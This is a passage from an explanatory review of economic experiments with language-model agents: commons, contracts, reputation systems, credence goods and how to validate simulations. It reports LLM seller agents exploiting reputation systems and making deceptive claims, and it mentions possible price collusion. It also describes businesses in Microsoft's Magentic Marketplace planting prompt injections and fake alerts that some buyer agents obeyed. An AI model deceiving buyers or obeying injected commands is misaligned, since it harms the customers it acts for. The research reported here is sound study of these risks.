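Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The resource lasted the full 12 months in 53% of runs with GPT-4o, 47% with Claude 3 Opus and 40% with GPT-4 Turbo. With most of the other models, it never lasted that long. These models are now old, so the experiments that added or removed one part of the set-up are more useful than the ranking.

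When the researchers removed the monthly discussion from runs with the four best models, overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. The agents had mostly used the discussion to agree on limits. Threats did little to limit overuse, since punishment and excuses together made up only about 1% of what the agents wrote.

Poor foresight was another cause of collapse. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Giving agents a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made the resource last four months longer on average. The researchers present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody does that?" kind, but the sentence also told agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly by doing the arithmetic for them. Testing a version that asked the question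 without giving the number would separate the two explanations.

The agreements were also fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they could not force it to. A successor to the fishery experiments, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), studies agents that can change the rules.

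### Agreements that bind

Tewolde and colleagues gave agents mediators and contracts, which can remove the incentive to cheat in a way that talk alone cannot. Each agent proposed a plan for the mediator or a contract, the group voted, and the program carried out the winning proposal. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both handed over their decisions, and defect on behalf of a player that did so alone. A player that stayed out and defected would then earn 1, instead of the 2 it would earn if both handed over their decisions.

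A contract could require a defector to pay 2 to a partner that cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating with a defector would earn 0 + 2 = 2. Each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other did, even if it didn't trust the other player or expect to meet it again.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players. For repetition and reputation, this holds as long as further rounds are likely enough. The large differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used each mechanism. Contracts did best on average, but the models shared the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Claude was sometimes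 too generous to models that defected.

Sellers could use the same tool to form a cartel. Suppose the two sellers in the pricing table sign a contract that requires either one to pay 6 to the other if it undercuts. Undercutting then earns 15 − 6 = 9, less than the 10 from keeping its price high too. A seller that keeps its price high while the other undercuts gets 2 + 6 = 8, more than the 6 it would earn by also pricing low. Both therefore price high, and their customers, who are not party to the contract, pay more. A platform that enforces agreements between agents would therefore have to check how those agreements affect people outside them.

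## Trust and fraud when sellers know more than buyers

A contract works only if someone can check that both sides have kept it. In Tewolde and colleagues' games every move was visible to the program, and in Smith's market each buyer knew exactly what a unit was worth. Someone buying a used car or a course of medical treatment usually knows much less than the seller.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this gap in knowledge can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price.

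At a price of $1,000, owners keep any car worth more than that to them. The cars on offer are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car on offer is now worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price $p$ up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth

$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75\,p$$

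to a buyer, which is always less than the price. No cars sell, and the market loses an average gain of $500 per car.

Nobody in this example lies, but Akerlof argued that sellers who misdescribe their goods drive out honest business as well as costing buyers money. He also described a remedy, in which a merchant who can recognise good cars guarantees them and keeps up to the whole difference between what owners and buyers think a car is worth.

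Some goods are hard to judge even after buying them. Economists call wine an experience good because people learn its quality by drinking it. A car repair is a credence good because, even if the car runs perfectly afterwards, its owner doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Reputation is more likely to protect buyers of experience goods, since a disappointed buyer can warn others.

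### Reputation among trading programs

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five published reputation systems in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Buyers paid first and learned 14 days later whether the seller had been honest. A third of the sellers always delivered, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a strategy designed to beat the system. On a $100 sale, a seller earned $25 by delivering and $100 by sending nothing.

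One of the five, the Beta Reputation System, counts a seller's past honest sales $h$ and dishonest sales $d$, including those that other buyers report. In its basic form, it estimates the chance that the next sale will be honest as

$$\frac{h+1}{h+d+2}$$

A seller with eight honest sales and two dishonest ones scores 75%, and a newcomer scores 50%.

The table shows what each kind of seller earned in the second half of a 1,000-day run, as a percentage of an honest seller's profit.

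| System | Cheats at random | Cheats, then opens a new account | Sells through many accounts | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 5,573 | 332 | 146 |
| Beta | 63 | 229 | 307 | 126 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 310 | 318 | 225 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 263 | 492 | 200 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 292 | 521 | 35 |

Four of the systems let honest sellers earn more than sellers who cheated at random. Tran and Cohen's system did not, because its buyers relied only on their own experience, which is of little use in a large market where sellers come and go.

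Sellers who cheated and then opened new accounts defeated all five systems. Under the Beta formula, a seller with two honest sales and six dishonest ones scores 30%, but can return to 50% by opening a new account. Under that system, these cheaters' sales were worth only 57% as much as honest sellers' sales, but the cheaters had no costs, so they made more than twice as much profit.

The sellers with many accounts had an advantage even without cheating. If a buyer chooses at random among ten equally rated offers and one seller made nine of them, that seller gets the order 90% of the time.

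Unlike the others, Basic Trunits requires a seller to set aside units of trust in proportion to the value of each sale, and the seller loses them if it cheats. This stopped random cheaters and sellers who built up a good name on small sales and then cheated on large ones. But each new account came with some units, so a cheater could get more by opening new accounts.

Buyers in these runs always reported truthfully, and false ratings would have made the reputation systems work less well. Under the Beta formula, 20 invented good reports raise the score of the seller with two honest and six dishonest sales from 30% to 77%. TRAVOS guards against this by giving less weight to reviewers who have been unreliable, but Kerr and Cohen think this made buyers slower to accept true reports. Each of the planned attacks earned more under TRAVOS than under Beta.

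### When the buyer never finds out

A dishonest expert can cheat in several ways. A mechanic may do too little to fix the car, replace parts that were fine, or charge for work that was never done. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, cite a US Department of Transportation survey's estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

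Their own experiment had 936 participants, in groups of four buyers and four sellers who traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could tell which. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while the major treatment cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer and seller who did not trade got 1.6 each.

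Without any rules, a selfish seller always supplies the minor treatment and charges for the major one. The minor treatment solves the problem half the time, so it is worth 5 to the buyer on average. Buyers get 1.6 if they stay away, so they will pay at most 3 when prices are whole numbers. At that price the seller earns 3 − 2 = 1 after the cost of the treatment, less than the 1.6 it would get by not trading. The market should therefore collapse, much as Akerlof's does.

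In theory, either of two rules prevents this:

- **Liability.** The seller must supply a treatment that solves the problem. It will still charge for the major one every time, but buyers accept a price of up to 8 because they know the treatment will work.
- **Verifiability.** The buyer can see which treatment the seller supplied, so the seller can't charge for the other. If the seller posts prices of 6 and 10, it earns 4 on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one.

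Only liability improved market outcomes. When buyers could not choose between sellers or recognise them, it raised the share of encounters that ended in a trade from about half to over 80%, and efficiency from below 20% to above 80%. Verifiability had no significant effect, because sellers seldom set prices that earned them the same profit on both treatments. At prices of 6 and 8, for example, a seller earns 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so it gains by providing the minor treatment to a buyer who needs the major one. The rate of undertreatment was 60% with verifiability alone and 53% with neither rule.

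People also differed a good deal in honesty. With neither rule in force, 29% of sellers always supplied the minor treatment, and 27% always supplied the right one.

Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. In Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran's experiments with experience goods, by contrast, both reputation and competition helped. One likely reason for the difference is that a customer whose car runs after a repair may not realise that the bill was twice what it should have been.

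More buyers and lower prices may not improve a market, as the model behind Dulleck and colleagues' experiment shows. When sellers compete without liability or verifiability, the model predicts a price of 3 and trade with nearly every buyer. A seller earns only 1 per customer at that price, so it needs at least two customers to do better than staying out, and trade becomes concentrated. Every buyer still gets the minor treatment, and the market realises less than a seventh of the possible gains. Judging such a market therefore requires counting how many buyers got the treatment they needed.

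### False claims and guarantees

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies sellers' claims in a simulated online market called TruthMarketTwin. Sellers know the quality of their products, while buyers see only the advertisement and the seller's reputation. Language-model agents decide what to claim, what to buy, how to rate each other and whether to seek recourse. The agents exploited weaknesses in the reputation system on their own initiative. Enforcing warrants, which hold sellers responsible for their claims, reduced deception.

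This agrees with the result for liability among people, and a simple calculation shows when such a guarantee can work. In Kerr and Cohen's market, cheating on a $100 sale earns $75 more than honesty. Suppose the seller forfeits a deposit $D$ whenever the buyer discovers the fraud, which happens with probability $q$. Cheating stops paying when

$$q\,D > 75$$

Any deposit above $75 is enough if buyers always find out, but it has to exceed $300 if they find out only a quarter of the time. For a repair that nobody can judge even afterwards, $q$ is close to zero and no practical deposit is large enough. An enforced guarantee is therefore much easier to design against a false claim about a phone's battery than against a needless operation.

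### Buyers' agents and manipulation

A buyer's agent could reduce the seller's advantage by asking more questions than a person has time for. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language model. If a customer wanted a certain dish and outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked about prices and facilities, and paid for one of the offers. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

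When the program supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents can evidently uncover much hidden information through conversation, at least when businesses answer honestly.

When searches returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. They also took the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases. In its least biased test, GPT-4.1 still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

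Taking the first offer does harm only when offers differ in quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it explains part of the loss from longer lists, because early offers are more likely to come from unsuitable businesses. It also rewards quick replies over quality. A seller who held nine of ten equally fast accounts would make the first offer 90% of the time, so opening many accounts, a trick from Kerr and Cohen's market, might work on these agents too.

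The researchers then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others hid commands to the buyer's agent, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, but in the restaurant market the strongest injection, a fake emergency alert about competitors, won the manipulator an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. Prompt injections often won the manipulator every payment when the buyers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models. The two small models were also swayed by invented credentials and reviews.

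These models are now at least a year old, and the newest of them did best. The texts were also fixed in advance. A seller's agent that could try different wordings and keep those that worked would be a harder test.

### Which rules the experiments support

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes rules for markets like these. Each agent would have a lasting digital identifier and carry signed credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation that the agent had completed its past sales. For some activities, an account holder would have to prove they were a distinct person. Automated overseers would monitor trading using records that nobody can alter, freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to people. New laws would settle who is liable for an agent's actions, and could treat a group of agents working together as a single accountable body. The paper also recommends common technical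 standards, supervised pilot projects, and training and social protection for workers.

Liability has the best experimental support, from Dulleck and colleagues' experiment with people and from TruthMarketTwin, which used language models. But enforcement in the human experiment was perfect, because the program prevented sellers from providing less than the customer needed. A court or platform would have to establish what the customer had needed. The proposal also uses "liability" more broadly, to include who pays when an agent causes harm, which neither experiment tested.

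The case for unalterable records is weaker if they are used alone. A record can prove which treatment a seller supplied, but not that the treatment was necessary. Verifiability provided the same proof in the human experiment and had little effect. Records would be more useful as evidence for an expert who reviews disputed cases and can make the seller pay.

Kerr and Cohen's results support limits on new accounts, since cheaters who could easily open them defeated every system they tried. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests one kind of identifier, for short-lived agents, that needs no registration, so a cheater could discard it and make another. Requiring proof that each seller is a distinct person would prevent this, but not every kind of cheating. Sellers who were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones did not need new accounts, and they still did better than honest sellers under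 four of the five systems. Reputation scores would also have to account for the value of each sale, as Basic Trunits does.

Signed credentials would help against invented awards, because a buyer's agent could check whether the guide had issued the award. They would not protect an agent that obeys hidden commands. For credence goods, a certificate of a thousand completed sales may not show that the seller is honest, because customers may not have noticed that they were overcharged.

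None of these experiments tested automated overseers against fraud, although fines reduced collusion between firms more than a written ban did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study. Common standards would let agents reach more sellers, but the Microsoft agents made worse choices when they had more options. A pilot project could start by running Kerr and Cohen's attacks against language-model buyers with and without a limit of one account per seller.

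## When an old simulation result applies to language-model agents

In Kerr and Cohen's simulations, cheating sellers beat buyers that followed simple formulas. Anyone who expects the same tricks to work on language-model buyers assumes either that the cheaters' success didn't depend on those formulas or that language models share the formulas' weaknesses.

In their 2000 paper on shopbots, Kephart and colleagues at IBM raised an earlier version of this problem. They warned that theories based on centuries of human trade might not fit markets of software agents, which they called a "new species of economic agent". They expected these agents to decide faster than people and do some narrow tasks better, but to be less flexible. That describes a best-response pricing program well. A language model is slower than such a program and much more flexible, so theories based on the software of 2000 may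 not fit it either.

Spelled out, the argument for carrying an old result over to language-model agents goes like this:

1. The new market has the same rules and payoffs as the old one.
2. The old result came from those rules and payoffs, and not from how the agents decided.
3. Whatever the result did require of the agents, language-model agents have.
4. So the result will appear in the new market too.

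Hardly any simulation result depends on the rules alone. Even Gode and Sunder's random traders had to refuse trades that would lose them money. But the more a result depends on the rules, the less we need to check about the agents before applying it to language models.

An old result can also hold for language-model agents when the original argument for it does not. Bichler and colleagues' Gemini sellers produced price cycles much like IBM's, but for a different reason, so a remedy that worked on IBM's cycles might have no effect on Gemini's.

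### Are the rules and payoffs the same?

Small differences in rules can have large effects. Chupilkin's traders realised 88.6% of the possible gains in the call market, 71.5% in the double auction and about 66% when one side posted prices, regardless of which side it was. The call market is a sealed form of double auction, so two kinds of double auction differed by 17 percentage points. Chupilkin found that changing the rules alone shifted outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did.

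Some rules are easy to overlook because they are part of the program, such as the limit of 300 turns in one of the language-model versions of Smith's market. Timing is another example. IBM's sellers each kept a price for a short random interval and then changed it while the others' prices stayed the same, whereas Fish and colleagues' sellers all choose prices simultaneously in every period. In the small pricing game with three prices, a shop that cuts its price from 2.1 to 1.45 earns 2.18 if its rival's price stays the same, but only 1.45 if the rival makes the same cut at the same time.

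The agents also have to understand the rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had two groups of five agents pair up, either by negotiating freely or through procedures that used each agent's ranking of the other group. The procedures helped, but some agents seemed unable to follow the more complex ones, or misreported their preferences, and lost part of the gains that theory predicted. Some models also behaved more rationally than others under the same rules.

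A Q-learner is built to maximize the payoff the program gives it, while a language model reads that payoff as part of a story. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used a prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation. They point out that game theory's prediction applies only if the stated penalties are all that matter to the agent. A model might also respond to the idea of betraying an accomplice, in which case its actual payoffs differ from the stated ones.

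The simplest test is to run the old agents in the new program. If Q-learners no longer reach their old prices, the market has changed, and a different result with language models may be due to that change rather than to the models. A researcher can also quiz each model before the game, such as by asking what both players would earn after a given pair of moves. A model that answers correctly may still play badly, but wrong answers would show that it is not playing the intended game.

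### Did the rules produce the old result?

Gode and Sunder tested whether a market result depends on the kind of trader by keeping the rules and changing the traders. This method is more reliable when the traders are more varied. Calvano and colleagues found high prices across thousands of settings, but every seller was a Q-learner that learned only from the price it had just charged. Asker and colleagues showed that learning this way can strongly affect the result. Varying the settings of one kind of agent therefore can't show that a result would hold for other kinds.

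In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Zhengye Han (2026) uses a more careful design that varies the rules and the model's ability separately. In one task, the answer is one of 12 letters, and each of 16 cards carries a clue, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Several language-model workers each see a few cards. Under the rule being tested, a program checks each worker's report against the cards that worker saw, then puts the valid reports into a table for a final agent.

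With this rule, an 8-billion-parameter model was 58 percentage points more accurate than a 70-billion-parameter model that had the same cards and the same number of calls but no shared table. The rule worked only when the workers were dealt enough cards, because even a stronger model can't reason from a clue it never receives. Accuracy was 26% when three workers had two cards each, 96% when they had four each, and 100% when four workers covered all 16 cards.

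The most useful part of the design is a version with a broken rule, which keeps the same procedure but removes the information that is supposed to make it work. Zhengye Han credits a rule only with

$$\Gamma = (\text{gain from the working rule}) - (\text{gain from the broken rule})$$

If a procedure raises a score by 30 points when its mechanism works and by 25 when the mechanism is disabled, the mechanism accounts for only 5 points. The other 25 might come from extra calls to the model or a tidier prompt. In a market with reputation scores, a researcher could disable the mechanism by shuffling the scores at random among the sellers before buyers see them. If honest sellers did just as well with shuffled scores, reputation would not be the cause of their success.

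These tasks are mostly puzzles whose agents share a goal, so the numbers don't apply to markets. But they do suggest that a rule stops helping once a model can do the same job by itself, so a result that comes from a rule may disappear with the next generation of models.

### What the result required of the agents

Old simulation results depend on different abilities in their agents. The naming game needs agents that remember a name and repeat it. Tesauro and Kephart's milder price wars need sellers that predict a rival's reply and act on the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a language model can predict what a partner will do without using the prediction, as GPT-4 did when it failed to take turns. To tell whether an agent has the required ability, a researcher must therefore look at its moves as well as its answers to questions.

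Language-model agents also bring things that the old agents lacked, and any of these could change the result.

#### They have read about the experiments

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the actors. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three language models a text version of the experiment with scripted peers. The prompts either named the Asch experiment or presented a routine task, and used either the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols. The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer, in per cent.

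| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the right answer and then gave a different one. It may have been reproducing a famous result or treating the experiment's name as an instruction to conform. The larger Llama model seemed unaffected until the prompt also described it as warm and cooperative. With both the name and that description in the prompt, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version of the experiment and 4% on the invented version, which is consistent with recall of the original.

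Familiarity doesn't always have this effect. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, and found almost no sign of it in any version, including those that named it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of familiar games such as tic-tac-toe. They often recognised mildly disguised games and seldom recognised more heavily disguised ones, but most played about equally well either way. Flint Ashery and colleagues deny that training text explains their naming-game results, but they agree that such contamination is an important problem for the field.

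Bose's design would suit a pricing experiment. One prompt could mention a study of algorithmic collusion, and another could mention only a shop. One version could use the costs and demand from Calvano and colleagues, and another could use an unfamiliar product and new numbers that keep the same incentives. If prices rose only when the prompt mentioned the study, the result would be little evidence of how agents would set prices in a shop.

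#### They respond to wording and to the size of numbers

One way to test how models handle numbers is to change the currency unit, as in the audit for collusion. If the pricing table gave profits in cents, the patience needed for a grim trigger would still be (1,500 − 1,000)/(1,500 − 600) = 5/9. A Q-learner that picks the best entry in its table would also make the same choices, as long as its starting values were converted to cents.

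Han, Huynh and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. A lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games per model at each scale. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

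| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models didn't all change in the same direction as the penalties grew. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as they grew. An average over all five models would not describe any of them well. The experiment also can't separate the size of a number from how it is written, so decimal points may be part of the cause.

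Instructions about character were no more reliable. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. This effect reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini but held at every scale for Qwen and Grok. A modeller therefore can't create a population of selfish agents just by calling them selfish in the prompt.

#### They explore little, can talk and often share a model

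The evidence on exploration is indirect, since none of these experiments was designed to measure it. Some of Lee's Gemini sellers never moved from an opening price that was far too high, agents in the Nepalese town kept choosing an action that nearly always failed, and most buyers' agents in Microsoft's marketplace took the first offer. Old results that depend on trial and error may therefore not appear with language models, or appear much later. But a model can sometimes work out a good price without trying it. A direct test would include a profitable price that the prompt gives no reason to expect, then count how many periods each kind of agent takes to find it.

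The old pricing programs exchanged only prices. Language-model agents can exchange sentences, which helped them limit their catch in Piatti and colleagues' simulated fishery. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) object in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that free text is inefficient and ambiguous. For example, "A car is coming" can be information or a warning. Between sellers, "I expect prices to recover" could be a forecast or an invitation to collude. La Malfa and colleagues did not measure how such messages affect a market. A researcher could test this by running the same market with no messages, with free text, and with a short list of permitted messages.

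Many simulations fill a population with copies of one model. Bose did this when repeating an experiment on false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The copies agreed with each other far more than people do, so they underestimated agreement by 4 to 19 points, the reverse of the human error. Bose treats this as a fault in the experiment, because the copies' estimates would have been reasonable for a human population.

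Voting among copies doesn't remove an error they all make. In another of Zhengye Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, and repeated sampling, voting and debate all preserved the mistake. Checking each report against its source worked much better. Any earlier result that depends on traders disagreeing may therefore not hold in a population of copies. Before relying on such a result, researchers can present the same situation to each agent separately and measure how much their choices differ.

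### Stand-ins for people and agents in their own right

Researchers use language-model agents for two purposes that need different evidence. One is to learn about people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) describes language models as implicit computational models of humans, because of how developers train them. Economists can give such a model money, information and preferences, then see what it does. When Horton and colleagues repeated several well-known experiments this way, the results were qualitatively similar to the originals.

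*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects stronger evidence for this use. In one study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model, which predicted the person's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

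Anthis and colleagues also list five problems, which they consider solvable: too little variety, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers that come from non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. The lack of variety appears in a game where each player receives the 11 to 20 points they request, plus 20 more if they request exactly one fewer than their opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always choose 19 or 20. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and recommends that researchers limit their claims accordingly.

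Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, are more sceptical. They reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether the simulation looked believable to a reader. In some studies, the judge was a language model. When a study instead compares its output with a well-known social pattern, the model may have learned that pattern from the research that first described it.

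The two sides are partly talking about different things. The best results that Anthis and colleagues cite concern people who answer questions one at a time. Larooij and Törnberg left the interview study out of their review because its agents do not interact. A model that predicts individuals fairly well can still be wrong about a market, because errors that all its copies share don't cancel out when the copies trade. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend the method only for pilot and exploratory studies, and Henning and colleagues advise against even those uses for asset markets.

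Other researchers study the agents themselves, because companies are going to use them. As with Chupilkin's bargaining pairs, this research doesn't require the agents to resemble people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* uses human results as a benchmark. It calls a model aligned with a market institution if the model achieves what that institution delivers for humans, which a model could do while trading quite unlike a person.

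This second use needs its own evidence. The simulation must match the set-up the firm will use, its result must hold under harmless changes in wording, and researchers must check it again after each update. It matters less here whether the model is familiar with published experiments. A selling agent that raises prices because its training data described collusion still overcharges customers. But if it does so only when the prompt resembles a research paper, the experiment won't predict what happens in a shop.

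### How modellers checked their work before

In 1967 Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger proposed checking a simulation against reality in three steps: state the assumptions, test them against data where possible, and compare the model's inputs and outputs with those of the real system. In practice, modellers of artificial societies mostly relied on weaker checks. They asked whether a model reproduced a known pattern, whether someone else could rebuild it, and whether the result held when the settings changed.

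Each check has caught errors or exposed limits, as when Ehrentreich rebuilt the Santa Fe stock market and Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's norms model. But matching a pattern can't identify its cause, as Choi and Choi point out for financial markets. Larooij and Törnberg report that researchers could almost never reproduce one another's models and that some findings turned out to be software bugs. Many modellers had also chosen their agents' rules by intuition, without data.

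Testing the settings thoroughly soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Five values for each of three settings make 125 combinations, but five values for each of ten make nearly 10 million. With a language model, every word of the prompt is a setting, and each run costs far more than in an older simulation. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask researchers to at least check the mechanism or outcome that the model is supposed to explain, use evidence from real people, and repeat runs with a few changes to the most important settings. When the agents themselves are the subject of study, rather than stand-ins for people, the equivalent of evidence from real people is evidence from the deployed system.

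La Malfa and colleagues think that the new work has forgotten much of what older research on multi-agent systems had learned. They make four complaints:

- Developers train language models to answer a user, not to compete or cooperate with other agents. A prompt or a central program then assigns the social roles.
- Designers build environments around language models, usually in text, although older designers made few assumptions about which agents would enter.
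- Agents mostly act in a fixed order or all at once. In a collection of more than 1,400 papers, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 that modelled or discussed agents acting at independent times.
- Researchers report emergence without measuring it. Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a metric for it.

La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge counterarguments to each complaint. For example, a central program may be enough for many practical tasks, and biologists also study flocks and ant colonies largely by observation. The survey dates from early 2025, so newer work may do better. Several of the experiments on conventions, for instance, measure exactly how often a population agrees.

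The complaint about environments matters most to anyone who wants to reuse an old result. If a market accepts only agents that read and write prose, researchers can't run a Q-learner or a random trader in it, which would be the easiest way to check whether the rules have changed. A market program that accepts a price from any source avoids this problem.
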